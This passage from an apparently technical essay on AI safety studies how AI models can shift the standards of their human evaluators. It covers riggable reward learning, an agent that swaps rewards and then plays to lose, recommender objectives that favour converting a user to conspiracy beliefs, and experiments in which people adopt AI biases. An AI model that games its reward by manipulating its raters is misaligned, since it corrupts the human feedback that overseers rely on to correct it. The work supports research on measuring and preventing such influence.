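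As analogies, these results still suggest what to test. Evaluators who divide their time among several models may be less influenced by each, just as each of several firms had only a fraction of a monopolist's power. But that result assumed that each person dealt with a single firm, and evaluators may be influenced by many models together. In Chatbot Arena, seventeen of the eighteen unchanged models with enough votes drew significantly more "both are bad" votes over time. Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge each model by a standard they have formed from AI models in general. If so, the industry as a whole could have a lot of power over evaluators even if each developer had little.

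The lesson about personalization also applies without a market. Letting a model treat each evaluator differently adds to its action set without removing anything, since it can still treat them all alike, so personalization cannot lower $P$.

### Distance and direction

Suppose four evaluators rate one anchor item, and a new model would shift their ratings like this:

| Evaluator | Shift | Distance |
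|---|---|---|
| First | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | +0.1 | 0.2 |

The mean distance of 0.2 is this model's contribution to $P$. It measures how much individual judges have changed, even where their changes cancel out. The signed shift of 0.1 measures how much the group's average rating has changed, which matters more to a developer who pools everyone's ratings. The signed shift cannot exceed the mean distance, so it is also a lower bound on $P$.

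Averaging signed shifts over different items can hide the changes that matter most for training. Suppose evaluators used to give a careful, correct answer 7 points and a confident, wrong one 4. After a month with a very confident model, they give the correct answer 6 and the wrong one 5. The average rating is still 5.5 and the average signed shift is zero, but the mean distance is one point and the gap between the answers has fallen from three points to one. If ratings worked like rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula, the share of evaluators choosing the correct answer would drop from 95 to 73 percent. Signed shifts are therefore best reported separately for each kind of item.

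A recent measure of influence between AI models also keeps directions apart. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, tested seven openly available language models on three tasks, including spotting sarcasm. A judge model and a peer model each labelled the same text and explained their choice. If they disagreed, the judge saw the peer's label and explanation and then decided again. The researchers ran each round ten times to estimate how the judge's probability of choosing the peer's label $y$ had changed:

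$$\Delta = p_{\text{after}}(y) - p_{\text{before}}(y)$$

A judge might call a text sarcastic in two runs out of ten. If that rises to nine out of ten after the judge reads the peer's argument for sarcasm, the shift is 0.7 and counts as influence. If it falls to zero instead, the shift is −0.2 and counts as backfiring, because the judge has moved away from the peer's view.

Laustsen and colleagues report the two kinds of shift separately so that one does not mask the other. In the sarcasm task, Alibaba's Qwen-72B reacted strongly to Meta's Llama-70B, often in the opposite direction, with a backfiring score of −0.58. The influence score of only 0.13 would, on its own, have suggested that Qwen was resistant. The shifts of the four evaluators can be split in the same way. Upward shifts contribute 0.15 to the mean distance and downward shifts contribute 0.05, and subtracting the second figure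 from the first gives the signed shift. The published scores cannot be combined this directly, because the backfiring score measures how strong a backfire is when one occurs, and the frequency of backfires is a separate figure.

The peer score also measures a more immediate effect than performative power over evaluators, because the judge reconsiders the same text that the peer has just discussed. The judge may also be right to change its judgment. Anchor items show whether a model's influence carries over to answers it has never discussed.

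Some of the results are still useful for designing tests with people. Influence scores varied more between judges (standard deviation 0.19) than between peers (0.10). If that holds for people, a value of $P$ measured on contractors may be a poor estimate for the public. A judge could also be consistent and still easily influenced. Google's Gemma-27B gave the same label in all ten runs for 99.95 percent of the sarcasm texts, yet its average influence score as a judge was 0.89. Hiding Qwen's own earlier answer from it raised Llama's influence score from 0.13 to 0.76, so a study of human evaluators should decide in advance whether people can see their earlier ratings.

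### Ratings that differ without any influence

People seldom rate the same item identically twice. Suppose an evaluator's opinion of an item stays at $m$, and each rating adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The two ratings are $x_1 = m + e_1$ and $x_2 = m + e_2$, and their difference is $e_2 - e_1$. The variances of independent errors add up, so this difference has variance $2\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ has an average absolute value of $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Therefore

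$$\mathbb{E}\,|x_2 - x_1| = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma \cdot \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,\sigma$$

The noise floor is the distance that appears when the model has no influence. In Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, scientists who rated the same research idea twice, on a scale from 0 to 10, had a rating error of 1.585 points, which puts the floor at about 1.8 points. That error includes every discrepancy between the two ratings, so some of it may be genuine change. Even so, anyone who put raw ratings into the formula would credit a model that influenced nobody with 1.8 points of power. Recruiting more evaluators would make this estimate more precise but would not lower it, so the definition above uses each person's average rating instead of a single one.

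Subtracting the floor doesn't recover the true shift. If a model made every evaluator half a point more generous, the average distance would rise only from 1.79 to 1.83, because most errors are larger than half a point and about half of them go the other way, cancelling most of the shift. Averaging $k$ independent ratings on each occasion divides the floor by $\sqrt{k}$, so lowering it to 0.2 points would take about eighty ratings each time. Laustsen and colleagues could rerun their AI judges with no memory of earlier ratings, but people remember what they answered before.

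A better remedy is to add a group of comparable evaluators who have not been exposed to the model under test and who rate the same anchor items on the same dates. Ideally, evaluators are assigned to the two groups at random. The unexposed group's ratings will also change between dates because of rating error, growing familiarity with the task and general changes in taste. The difference between the two groups' average signed changes estimates the model's signed effect. With a rating error of 1.585 points and a thousand evaluators in each group, this estimate has a standard error of 0.10 points, so a shift of half a point would be easy to detect.

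The exposed group's average distance can exceed the unexposed group's by at most the average size of the shifts the model caused. The excess is therefore a lower bound on $P$, though often a weak one. In the half-point example, it is just 0.04.

Another lower bound doesn't require anyone to rate an item twice. Researchers can compare the distributions of ratings in the two groups using the Wasserstein distance, which is never larger than the average movement of individuals. If the four evaluators first gave ratings of 6.0, 6.2, 7.0 and 8.0, their new ratings would be 6.2, 6.0, 7.0 and 8.4. The first two evaluators have swapped ratings, which leaves the distribution unchanged. Only the fourth evaluator's change affects it, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1, while the average individual movement is 0.2. Rating errors don't invalidate the bound if they have the same distribution in both groups,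 because they don't increase the distance between the two distributions of ratings. Random samples differ by chance, so this estimate also has a floor above zero even when no ratings have shifted, but that floor shrinks as the groups grow.

People with no exposure to AI models are becoming hard to find. Chen and colleagues looked at each visitor's first recorded vote on Chatbot Arena and found that, for the same pair of models, newcomers became more likely to call both answers bad, by 1.25 percentage points a month. Many had presumably used AI elsewhere. Other models may have shaped the standards of someone who has never used the tested model, so comparing exposed and unexposed people shows only what the tested model adds. That is the relevant quantity for one developer's power, since the other models would exist anyway. If the tested model has also influenced the unexposed group indirectly,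 through colleagues or text online, the comparison will usually understate its effect.

Chen and colleagues propose a more direct experiment, in which people work with stronger or weaker AI on matched tasks and then rate the same saved pairs of answers. A later session would show how long any effect lasts. Their data let them correct for shared drift in the ratings but not run this experiment. For each model, they estimated the drift from pairs that did not include that model and subtracted it. This reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points. The correction makes scores from different months comparable but doesn't identify what caused the drift. If one popular model had made everyone stricter, the subtraction would have removed its influence along with the rest of the shared drift.

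### A cap on the score that influence can add

Proposition 1, the limit on what an operator can gain by steering, can also limit how much a model gains by changing its judges. Suppose that when anchor ratings move by an average of one point, the average rating of any model's answers moves by at most $L$ points. Then

$$S(f,f) - S(\phi,f) \;\le\; L \cdot A(f) \;\le\; L \cdot P$$

With $L = 1$ and $P = 0.2$, changes in the judges could account for at most 0.2 points of a new model's score, which rules out the earlier example, where they accounted for 0.3. The proposition also covers models that nobody has trained yet. After its release, the model that would score highest with current evaluators can score at most $2LP = 0.4$ points below the best available model, even if that model succeeds by influencing its judges. If the first model scores 7.5, no available model could score above 7.9.

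The weak point of this cap is $L$. The original proposition measures distance using the same data that determine the loss. Anchor items are only a proxy for the answers that training rewards, and the cap fails if they don't resemble those answers.

Suppose evaluators score each answer by its accuracy plus $w$ times its warmth, and the anchor items are factual answers with a warmth of 0. A month with an effusive model raises $w$ from 0 to 1 for every evaluator. The anchor ratings don't change, so $A(f)$ is zero, but the model's own answers, which have a warmth of 2, gain two points each. No finite $L$ makes the inequality true, and a developer who assumed that $L$ was 1 would conclude that influence had added nothing to the model's scores.

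The developer can avoid this by saving a sample of the new model's answers and having both exposed and unexposed evaluators rate them. The difference between the two groups' ratings estimates $S(f,f) - S(\phi,f)$ without needing $L$. Rating the answers briefly exposes evaluators to the new model, so the unexposed group should see only a small batch.

That answers the question for only one model at a time. The cap needs an upper bound on $P$, and testing a few models gives only a lower bound. The untested models matter because training on fresh ratings favours whatever scores well. If one of them would gain by shifting its evaluators, training is more likely to find it than a researcher who picks a few models to test is.

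## Theories of reward learning that the learner can influence

Training on fresh ratings can favour models that shift their evaluators, because a single process both learns what people want and pursues it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied a general form of this problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. In their setting, an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns its reward function (which scores every possible course of events) from people while maximising it. The agent can influence those people, and it gets a higher score if they teach it a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

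### A child who asks one parent

The main example is a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent, whose answer determines whether the child is rewarded for becoming a banker or a doctor. The child decides which parent to ask but cannot influence what that parent says. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so a child with the banker reward gets 10 points and a child with the doctor reward gets 1.

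A world $\mu$ fixes what each parent would say, and a prior $\xi$ gives the probability of each world. A history $h$ records whom the child asked and what that parent said. The learning process $\rho$ turns a history into probabilities for the two reward functions, $P(R \mid h, \rho)$. In this example, these probabilities are always 0 or 1 because one answer is enough to determine the reward function.

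Write $\bar{R}(h)$ for the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history $h$. The process is unriggable if the expected result

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi)\,\bar{R}(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions), from any point in the history onwards. If the child can change this expected result, the process is riggable.

An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. The world alone must determine the reward function, or at least its probabilities, so that a history is only evidence about which world the child lives in:

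$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, since nobody can expect new evidence to move their beliefs in a direction of their choosing.

The prior determines which conditions the child's question meets. If the parents always agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", asking either of them reveals the same fact, so the process is uninfluenceable.

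If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is still unriggable, because the child has an even chance of each career whichever parent they ask. But it is no longer uninfluenceable. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of the banker reward, and one who asks the father becomes certain of the doctor reward. If the world alone determined the right reward, these two conclusions could not both be justified.

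In the third case, the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father is sure to say "doctor". This process is riggable, and the child is not really learning anything, because choosing which parent to ask amounts to choosing a career.

A learner may rig the process even when doing so lowers its score under every reward function. If asking the mother loses the child one point under either reward function, the child still asks her, because 9 points are better than 1, even though asking the father would score one point more under each function taken separately. The child would give up as many as nine points, the whole difference between the two rewards. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, and that for any riggable process there is some relabelling of the reward functions under which the best policy does.

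Unriggable processes can still produce bad behavior. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white, with a reward for white winning, or as black, with a reward for black winning. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without changing which side it will play. Each reward keeps its probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and then plays to lose.

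### How far the learned reward moves

Armstrong and colleagues classify learning processes but do not measure how much the learner can influence them. The calculation below does so for their example, using the measure from the previous section. The child is a population of one, and the data point is the reward function the child ends up with. The action set consists of asking the mother, which serves as the present arrangement, and asking the father. Let $d$ be the distance between the banker and doctor rewards.

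The child's choice of which parent to ask moves the learned reward by $d$ if the parents disagree and has no effect if they agree, so the mean distance is $d$ times the probability of disagreement. The shift in the expected reward is instead the difference between the average result of asking the mother and the average result of asking the father.

| Parents' answers | Type of process | Mean distance | Shift in expected reward |
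|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | Uninfluenceable | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Unriggable but influenceable | $d/2$ | 0 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | $d$ | $d$ |

When the answers are independent, only the mean distance detects the child's influence. The chess example is more extreme because the swap changes the agent's reward in every game. The mean distance in that example is $d$, while the shift in expected reward is zero.

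This kind of influence is also hard to observe. If researchers told a thousand children to ask their mothers and another thousand to ask their fathers, and the answers were independent, each group would have about five hundred future bankers. Comparing the two distributions would not reveal the influence, just as it would not for the jazz and metal fans who traded tastes. To find the $d/2$, the researchers would need to know what both parents of the same child would have said.

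However, a positive distance does not prove influence in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. Suppose the parents always agree, but the child may also ask nobody and stay torn between the careers, with a reward halfway between the two. Asking moves the reward by $d/2$ in every world, so $P$ is at least $d/2$, even though the child has only discovered a fact. Similarly, a model that points out a real error in an essay will change an evaluator's rating of it. If $P$ is zero, no available action changes the learned reward in any world, so the world alone determines the reward and the process is uninfluenceable.

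One of Armstrong and colleagues' theorems makes learning even harder to distinguish from influence. They prove that every unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. When the parents' answers are independent, for instance, the true reward could depend on both. If they disagree, it is an even mixture of the two careers' rewards. If both favour banking, it is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward, and the reverse if both favour medicine. A child who hears "banker" from one parent could be in either of two worlds, and the average reward over those worlds is exactly the banker reward. This child behaves just like the original one, but the true reward is now fixed, and choosing a parent only determines which half of the evidence the child sees.

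### Rewarding what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues also propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will have written in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. If the instruction instead refers to the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

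The test takes place in a simulated grid of twelve squares. The agent starts next to a pile of money, worth 10 points under the banker reward, and a stethoscope, worth 1 point under the doctor reward. The father is one square away, and the mother is two squares away in the other direction. Each move costs 0.1 points. An ordinary agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits, and if it visits neither, its reward stays an even mixture of the banker and doctor rewards. The counterfactual agent uses the answer the mother would have given if the agent had gone straight to her. Both agents learn by trial and error.

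| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Its score by its own reward | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Visits nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Visits the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
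| Always agree | Visits the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent wastes moves on a question whose answer is already certain, because only hearing the answer gives it the banker reward. In the second, it avoids asking because either parent would say "doctor", which would leave it with at most one point, whereas the mixed reward gives it half the value of the money. When the answers are independent, it asks the father because he is closer, and half the time it follows an answer the mother would have contradicted.

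The comparison favours the counterfactual agent by design, because this agent follows the mother's answer, which is also the standard of correctness. The results are more informative about the ordinary agent, which asks a pointless question in some worlds and avoids an important one in others.

For human evaluators, the counterfactual is the rating they would have given if they had never used the model, which developers can estimate from an unexposed group. If developers trained only on that group's ratings, and the group stayed unexposed, the model would have little to gain from changing anyone else's standards. But training would also miss anything useful that the exposed evaluators had learned. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a related drawback. A learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must settle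 a great deal in advance. Developers collect fresh ratings because they cannot do this.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) discusses this remedy and others that aim to remove incentives to influence people. One is to learn a model of a person's preferences, freeze it, and train the agent on the frozen version, which works well only if those preferences were worth keeping.

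### Preferences that depend on a person's state

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues examine what happens when they were not. The standard model of an agent's task, a Markov decision process, has states, actions, probabilities for moving between states, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can change both the outside world $s$ and the person:

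$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Carroll and colleagues describe a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, in which each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The same event can therefore be good by a person's present standards and bad by their later ones.

In the paper's central example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown the content at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. If the system stops showing it, he returns to his natural state. Each version of Bob would want his own preference followed even after he changed into the other.

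One natural objective is to add up Bob's ratings as he gives them, judging each moment by his state at that moment:

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Showing Bob the content yields −100 in the first step and +100 in the second, for a total of zero. Each further step adds another 100, so when the horizon $H$ is at least three steps, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on long-run engagement optimize roughly this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

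They also prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and no way back from the second. If the long-run average reward is higher in the second state than it could be in the first, then over a long enough horizon the best policy causes the move to the second state, however much reward is lost at first. The theorem is about the best possible policy, and only experiments can show whether training finds it.

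Shortening the horizon is not a reliable fix. Clickbait brings immediate reward but makes users distrust later recommendations, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead will choose clickbait that a system with a longer horizon would avoid. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

A developer could instead judge everything by Bob's initial preferences, as a frozen preference model does. If he starts in his natural state, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he returns to his natural state. Updating the preference model would not necessarily help, because Bob would keep asking for more of the same.

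This objective also does not reliably prevent new influence. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to become a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and to remain one, however unhappy he is.

A third objective judges everything by the person's final state, and Carroll and colleagues see a similarity with the usual way of training language models on human feedback. Evaluators rate an answer after reading it, so if the answer has changed their standards, they rate it by the new ones. Under this objective, converting Bob is optimal even when the horizon is a single step.

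Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective allows only policies that every reachable version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only such policy is doing nothing.

They define influence by comparison with a system that never acts: a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states they will pass through. This definition gives a yes or no. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, extend this work and propose a limit on the amount of influence. They compare a policy $\pi$ with a baseline policy $\pi_0$ at each time $t$:

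$$\Delta_t = \mathrm{dist}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Capping each $\Delta_t$ limits sudden changes, and capping their sum limits the total change. The formula averages first and then measures the distance, whereas performative power measures each person's distance first and then averages. In the parent example, with asking the mother as the baseline, $\Delta$ would be 0, 0 and $d$, so it would not detect the child's influence when the parents' answers are independent. The yes-or-no definition would not detect it either, because the probability of each career is the same either way.

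### Telling teaching from manipulation

The main objection to measuring influence by distance is that teaching and manipulation can produce the same number. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and lying on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates a nudge at −100 while she is tired, but once it has got her moving, she is glad of it and rates nudges at +100. Her situation has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. If each person's rating of the system's action serves as the anchor item, performative power is 200 points in both cases.

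Carroll and colleagues call such situations normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, although one could call nudging Diana paternalistic. But any measure computed only from the states, actions and ratings, including performative power, must score the two cases the same.

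One reply is that a measure of capacity does not have to judge legitimacy, because anyone who relies on the scores needs to know how large a change is, welcome or not. Judging legitimacy then requires separate evidence.

A Google DeepMind experiment supports keeping the two apart. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) studied 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants rated their belief about a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards, and then rated their belief again. The researchers told Gemini to use particular manipulative tactics in some conversations, and in others gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive.

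How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successfully it changed beliefs or behaviour, so counting tactics is a poor substitute for measuring those changes. The size of the changes is also a poor guide to how often the model used such tactics, because the measure included changes that came from honest persuasion, as performative power would.

The reply does not settle what to do when measured performative power is high. Suppose two assistants each shift anchor ratings by half a point, one by teaching evaluators to notice errors and the other by getting them used to flattery. A limit on performative power would treat both assistants alike, and training that penalised it would discourage the teaching as much as the flattery. Kanwal and Tran object similarly to the most cautious of Carroll and colleagues' objectives, which they expect would often recommend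 doing nothing. They consider influence on preferences unavoidable and want to govern it rather than eliminate it.

Several recent works address which changes are legitimate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often distinguish manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers which of a person's moral preferences an AI system should follow when they change over time, and argues that developers need to know why a preference changed, since a later judgment may reflect careful thought or a failure to consider all the information. The distance between two sets of ratings does not show which of these caused the change.

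Asking people whether they approve of the change is unreliable. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that were not really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. They did not treat a change in behaviour as a problem in itself. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

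In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and one said "it wasn't me". Such regret is useful evidence, but it comes late, and someone whose values have changed permanently may never feel it. Kanwal and Tran's requirements include later endorsement, judged from the person's final state. If that were the only requirement, what happened to Bob would be acceptable, because he is content after his conversion.

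They also propose a requirement that handles Bob's case better, which is that a system should not, in expectation, increase factual error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. If the conspiracy theories are false, converting Bob violates this rule, whereas Diana can welcome a nudge without believing anything untrue. The two cases share a mathematical structure, but the rule separates them by using information about beliefs that the structure leaves out.

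Developers could apply the same idea to evaluators by including anchor items with known correct answers. Evaluators who shifted towards the correct answers would appear to be learning from the system, while a shift away from them would be a warning sign. But Kanwal and Tran limit their rule to factual error, and many qualities that evaluators judge, such as tone and tact, have no established correct answers.

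The choice of baseline also involves a judgment about which influence is acceptable. People's standards change even without the system under study. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which extends Carroll and colleagues' concern from one user to a whole population, lists cultural drift, generational change and abrupt changes in living conditions among the causes. A group not exposed to the system captures these changes, but its members have also not been taught by anyone. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison may be a human tutor. If the baseline were evaluators who had trained with human experts, a model that taught the same lessons equally well would show little or no performative power, while a model that left its evaluators' errors uncorrected would show some.

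## Experiments that test whether AI changes a judge's standards

Most experiments on people and AI measure what they achieve together. To find out whether AI changes a person's standards, researchers have to follow the person over time and test how they judge alone. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) argues for measuring joint performance and unaided judgment separately, because good results with an AI's help reveal little about how someone will judge without it. It also argues that simple before-and-after comparisons are inadequate, because practice and experience change people anyway.

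### From people to a network and back

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tracked people's own judgments in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first experiment, which used a task with a known right answer, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces for half a second per array and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad. Participants chose "more sad" 53.08 percent of the time, a small bias that was strongest at the start and mostly faded with practice.

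The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays. The network classified 65.33 percent of them as more sad. When trained on correct labels instead, it was 96 percent accurate and had almost no bias. The amplification came from noise in the human answers, which were right only 63 percent of the time. A network that can't predict individual answers scores better by choosing the more common answer more often. When the researchers trained the network on random labels, 53 percent of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. A reward model fitted to noisy ratings might have a similar effect, because a language model trained against it will favour the higher-scoring kind of answer even if the difference in score is small.

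Fifty new people took part in the last stage. They first judged 150 arrays alone and called 49.9 percent of them more sad. On each of 300 further trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer to the same array, and could then change theirs. The main result is that the share of "more sad" first answers, which people gave before seeing the network's, rose from 50.72 percent in the first of six blocks to 61.44 percent in the last. That is about three quarters of the way from the participants' own baseline to the network's rate. The average over all 300 trials was 56.3 percent.

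Three more groups of fifty helped separate the effect of the answers from the effect of believing they came from an AI. Some saw answers from other people instead of the network, and some were told the wrong source.

| Source of the answers shown | What participants believed | Average rise in "more sad" first answers (percentage points) | Switched after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 | 33% |
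| Network | Another person | 3.9 | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 32% |
| People | Another person | 0.9 | 11% |

The rise in the last group was too small to distinguish from chance. Both the source and the label contributed to the learned bias over time, but the label affected whether people switched much more than the source did. Participants who saw human answers labelled as AI switched almost as often as those who saw the real network's answers, yet they learned less than half as much bias. How often people defer to an AI is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes their later judgments.

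The comparison does not show that people learn more from an AI than from an equally biased person, because the human answers were less biased and less consistent than the network's. The people who gave them chose "more sad" about 55 percent of the time, against 65 percent for the network.

Glickman and Sharot found the same kind of learning in a second task, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots travelled to the right. They worked in turn with an accurate program, a noisy one, and one that overestimated by 25 points on average, again giving their own estimates first. They overestimated by an average of 0.6 points when working alone and 2.7 points when working with the biased program. In a follow-up, 50 people worked with only the biased program for five blocks. Their bias averaged 5 points and grew from block to block.

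The accurate program reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Relative to the usual variation in answers, this improvement was as large as the bias people picked up from the biased program, but participants believed the accurate program had influenced them more. Asking evaluators how much a model has affected them would therefore tend to miss the kind of influence developers most need to find.

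A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers requested portraits of financial managers, 85 percent of the images showed White men. Participants chose which of six people, varied by race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw sets of the generated portraits for 1.5 seconds each and repeated the choices. The share of choices that went to White men rose from 32.4 to 38.2 percent. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28.4 to 27.3 percent, a difference of about 7 percentage points between the two changes.

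### A lower bound, and how long the change lasts

The faces experiment can be converted into an estimate of performative power. Let the data point for each person be the probability that they call an array from this balanced set more sad, and let the action be 300 trials with the network. The signed shift is again a lower bound, so

$$P \ge A(f) \ge |0.563 - 0.499| = 0.064$$

If only the last block counts, the bound is $0.614 - 0.499 = 0.115$. This second figure is closer to the definition used for evaluators, which compares people's judgments at the end of a period of exposure. A value of 1 would mean that everyone had gone from never answering "more sad" to always giving that answer.

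Both figures are estimates from before-and-after comparisons with fifty people. The 95 percent interval for the 56.3 percent average runs from 54 to 59 percent, so the first bound could be nearer 0.04. Practice or fatigue is unlikely to explain much of the shift, because the group that saw answers they knew were human changed by less than 0.01. However, that group was not strictly a no-exposure control, since it still saw human answers.

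The participants judged faces and never scored the network, so the result shows that an AI system can shift human judgments, but not how far a chatbot could shift those of its own raters. The network's bias was also an accident of its training data, so a different system might shift people further.

Glickman and Sharot measured the bias while people were still seeing the network's answers, and left open how long it would last. Other researchers have tested people after the AI's help ended. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants classified images of invented tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or light cells. They judged 60 samples with advice from a simulated AI that made systematic errors, then 25 without it. A similar earlier study, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, found that people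 kept making the AI's errors after its advice stopped, even on images they had not seen before.

The third of the 2026 experiments had 243 participants. One group worked alone throughout, and some of the others read a warning that AI can be wrong or biased. The warning gave some protection, but people who had received the AI's advice still made more errors than those who worked alone. A developer could therefore somewhat reduce a model's influence on its evaluators by changing the evaluators' instructions, without changing the model.

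These unaided trials came soon after the exposure. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed a study that tested people two months after a personalised AI dialogue had corrected their misconceptions about psychology. Those people still held fewer misconceptions than a group that had talked with an AI about something neutral. Some effects of a short AI conversation can therefore persist for months, but factual corrections may last longer than a bias in judging faces.

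Their review also includes a diagnosis experiment that illustrates a problem with using accuracy to detect learning. A person can score better on a set of cases by learning to tell sick patients from healthy ones, but if most of the patients are sick, they can also score better just by lowering their threshold for answering "sick". Balanced sets of items, like the one in the faces experiment, make such a change in threshold visible.

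### Small doses and long exposure

In the faces experiment, people's first answers were still within a percentage point of their baseline during the first fifty trials. If influence generally builds up this slowly, brief exposure should have little effect.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a very brief exposure on 2,784 annotators. Each annotator checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand but described them as an AI's suggestions. The first three suggestions were all correct for a randomly chosen half of the annotators and all wrong for the other half. The remaining seven, four of them wrong, were the same for everyone.

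The first three suggestions made no meaningful difference to how often people later accepted wrong figures or rejected correct ones. With so many participants, the experiment would probably have detected an effect large enough to matter. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have had firm beliefs about AI that three examples could not change, or that they may have checked every figure afresh. People who already had a favourable view of AI missed more errors.

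This null result is consistent with the faces experiment, because three suggestions are far less exposure than 300 trials. The task also differs from rating chatbot answers, because the correct emissions figure usually followed from the table and a few written rules, whereas a chatbot rater often has no such reference. Because both groups saw AI suggestions, the experiment compared a good first impression with a bad one and did not measure the effect of having an AI versus not having one.

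Chatbot Arena provides an unplanned test of whether a single encounter with a strong model immediately raises people's standards. The website, not the visitor, chooses which models appear in each comparison. If standards rose, people would be more likely to vote that both answers were bad in the next comparison. Chen and colleagues found no such effect. When the better model in the previous comparison was 100 rating points stronger, the share of "both are bad" votes changed by −0.11 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. The data are therefore consistent with an increase of at most about 0.07 points per encounter. An effect of that size would be too small to notice after one encounter, but if the effects accumulated, fifty encounters could produce an increase of 3.5 points.

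Over months, the same voters did become harsher. Among 24,508 voters recorded over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs of models rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. When Chen and colleagues compared only votes by the same voter on the same pair, at least a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that stricter newcomers replaced more lenient early users. However, voters were identified imperfectly, by network addresses that several people can share.

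The models on the site improved greatly over the same period. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 percent against a typical one from May 2023, counting ties as half a win. Yet people called both answers bad in 19.4 percent of all comparisons at the beginning and 20.6 percent at the end. By this measure, rising standards had apparently cancelled out the benefit of better answers.

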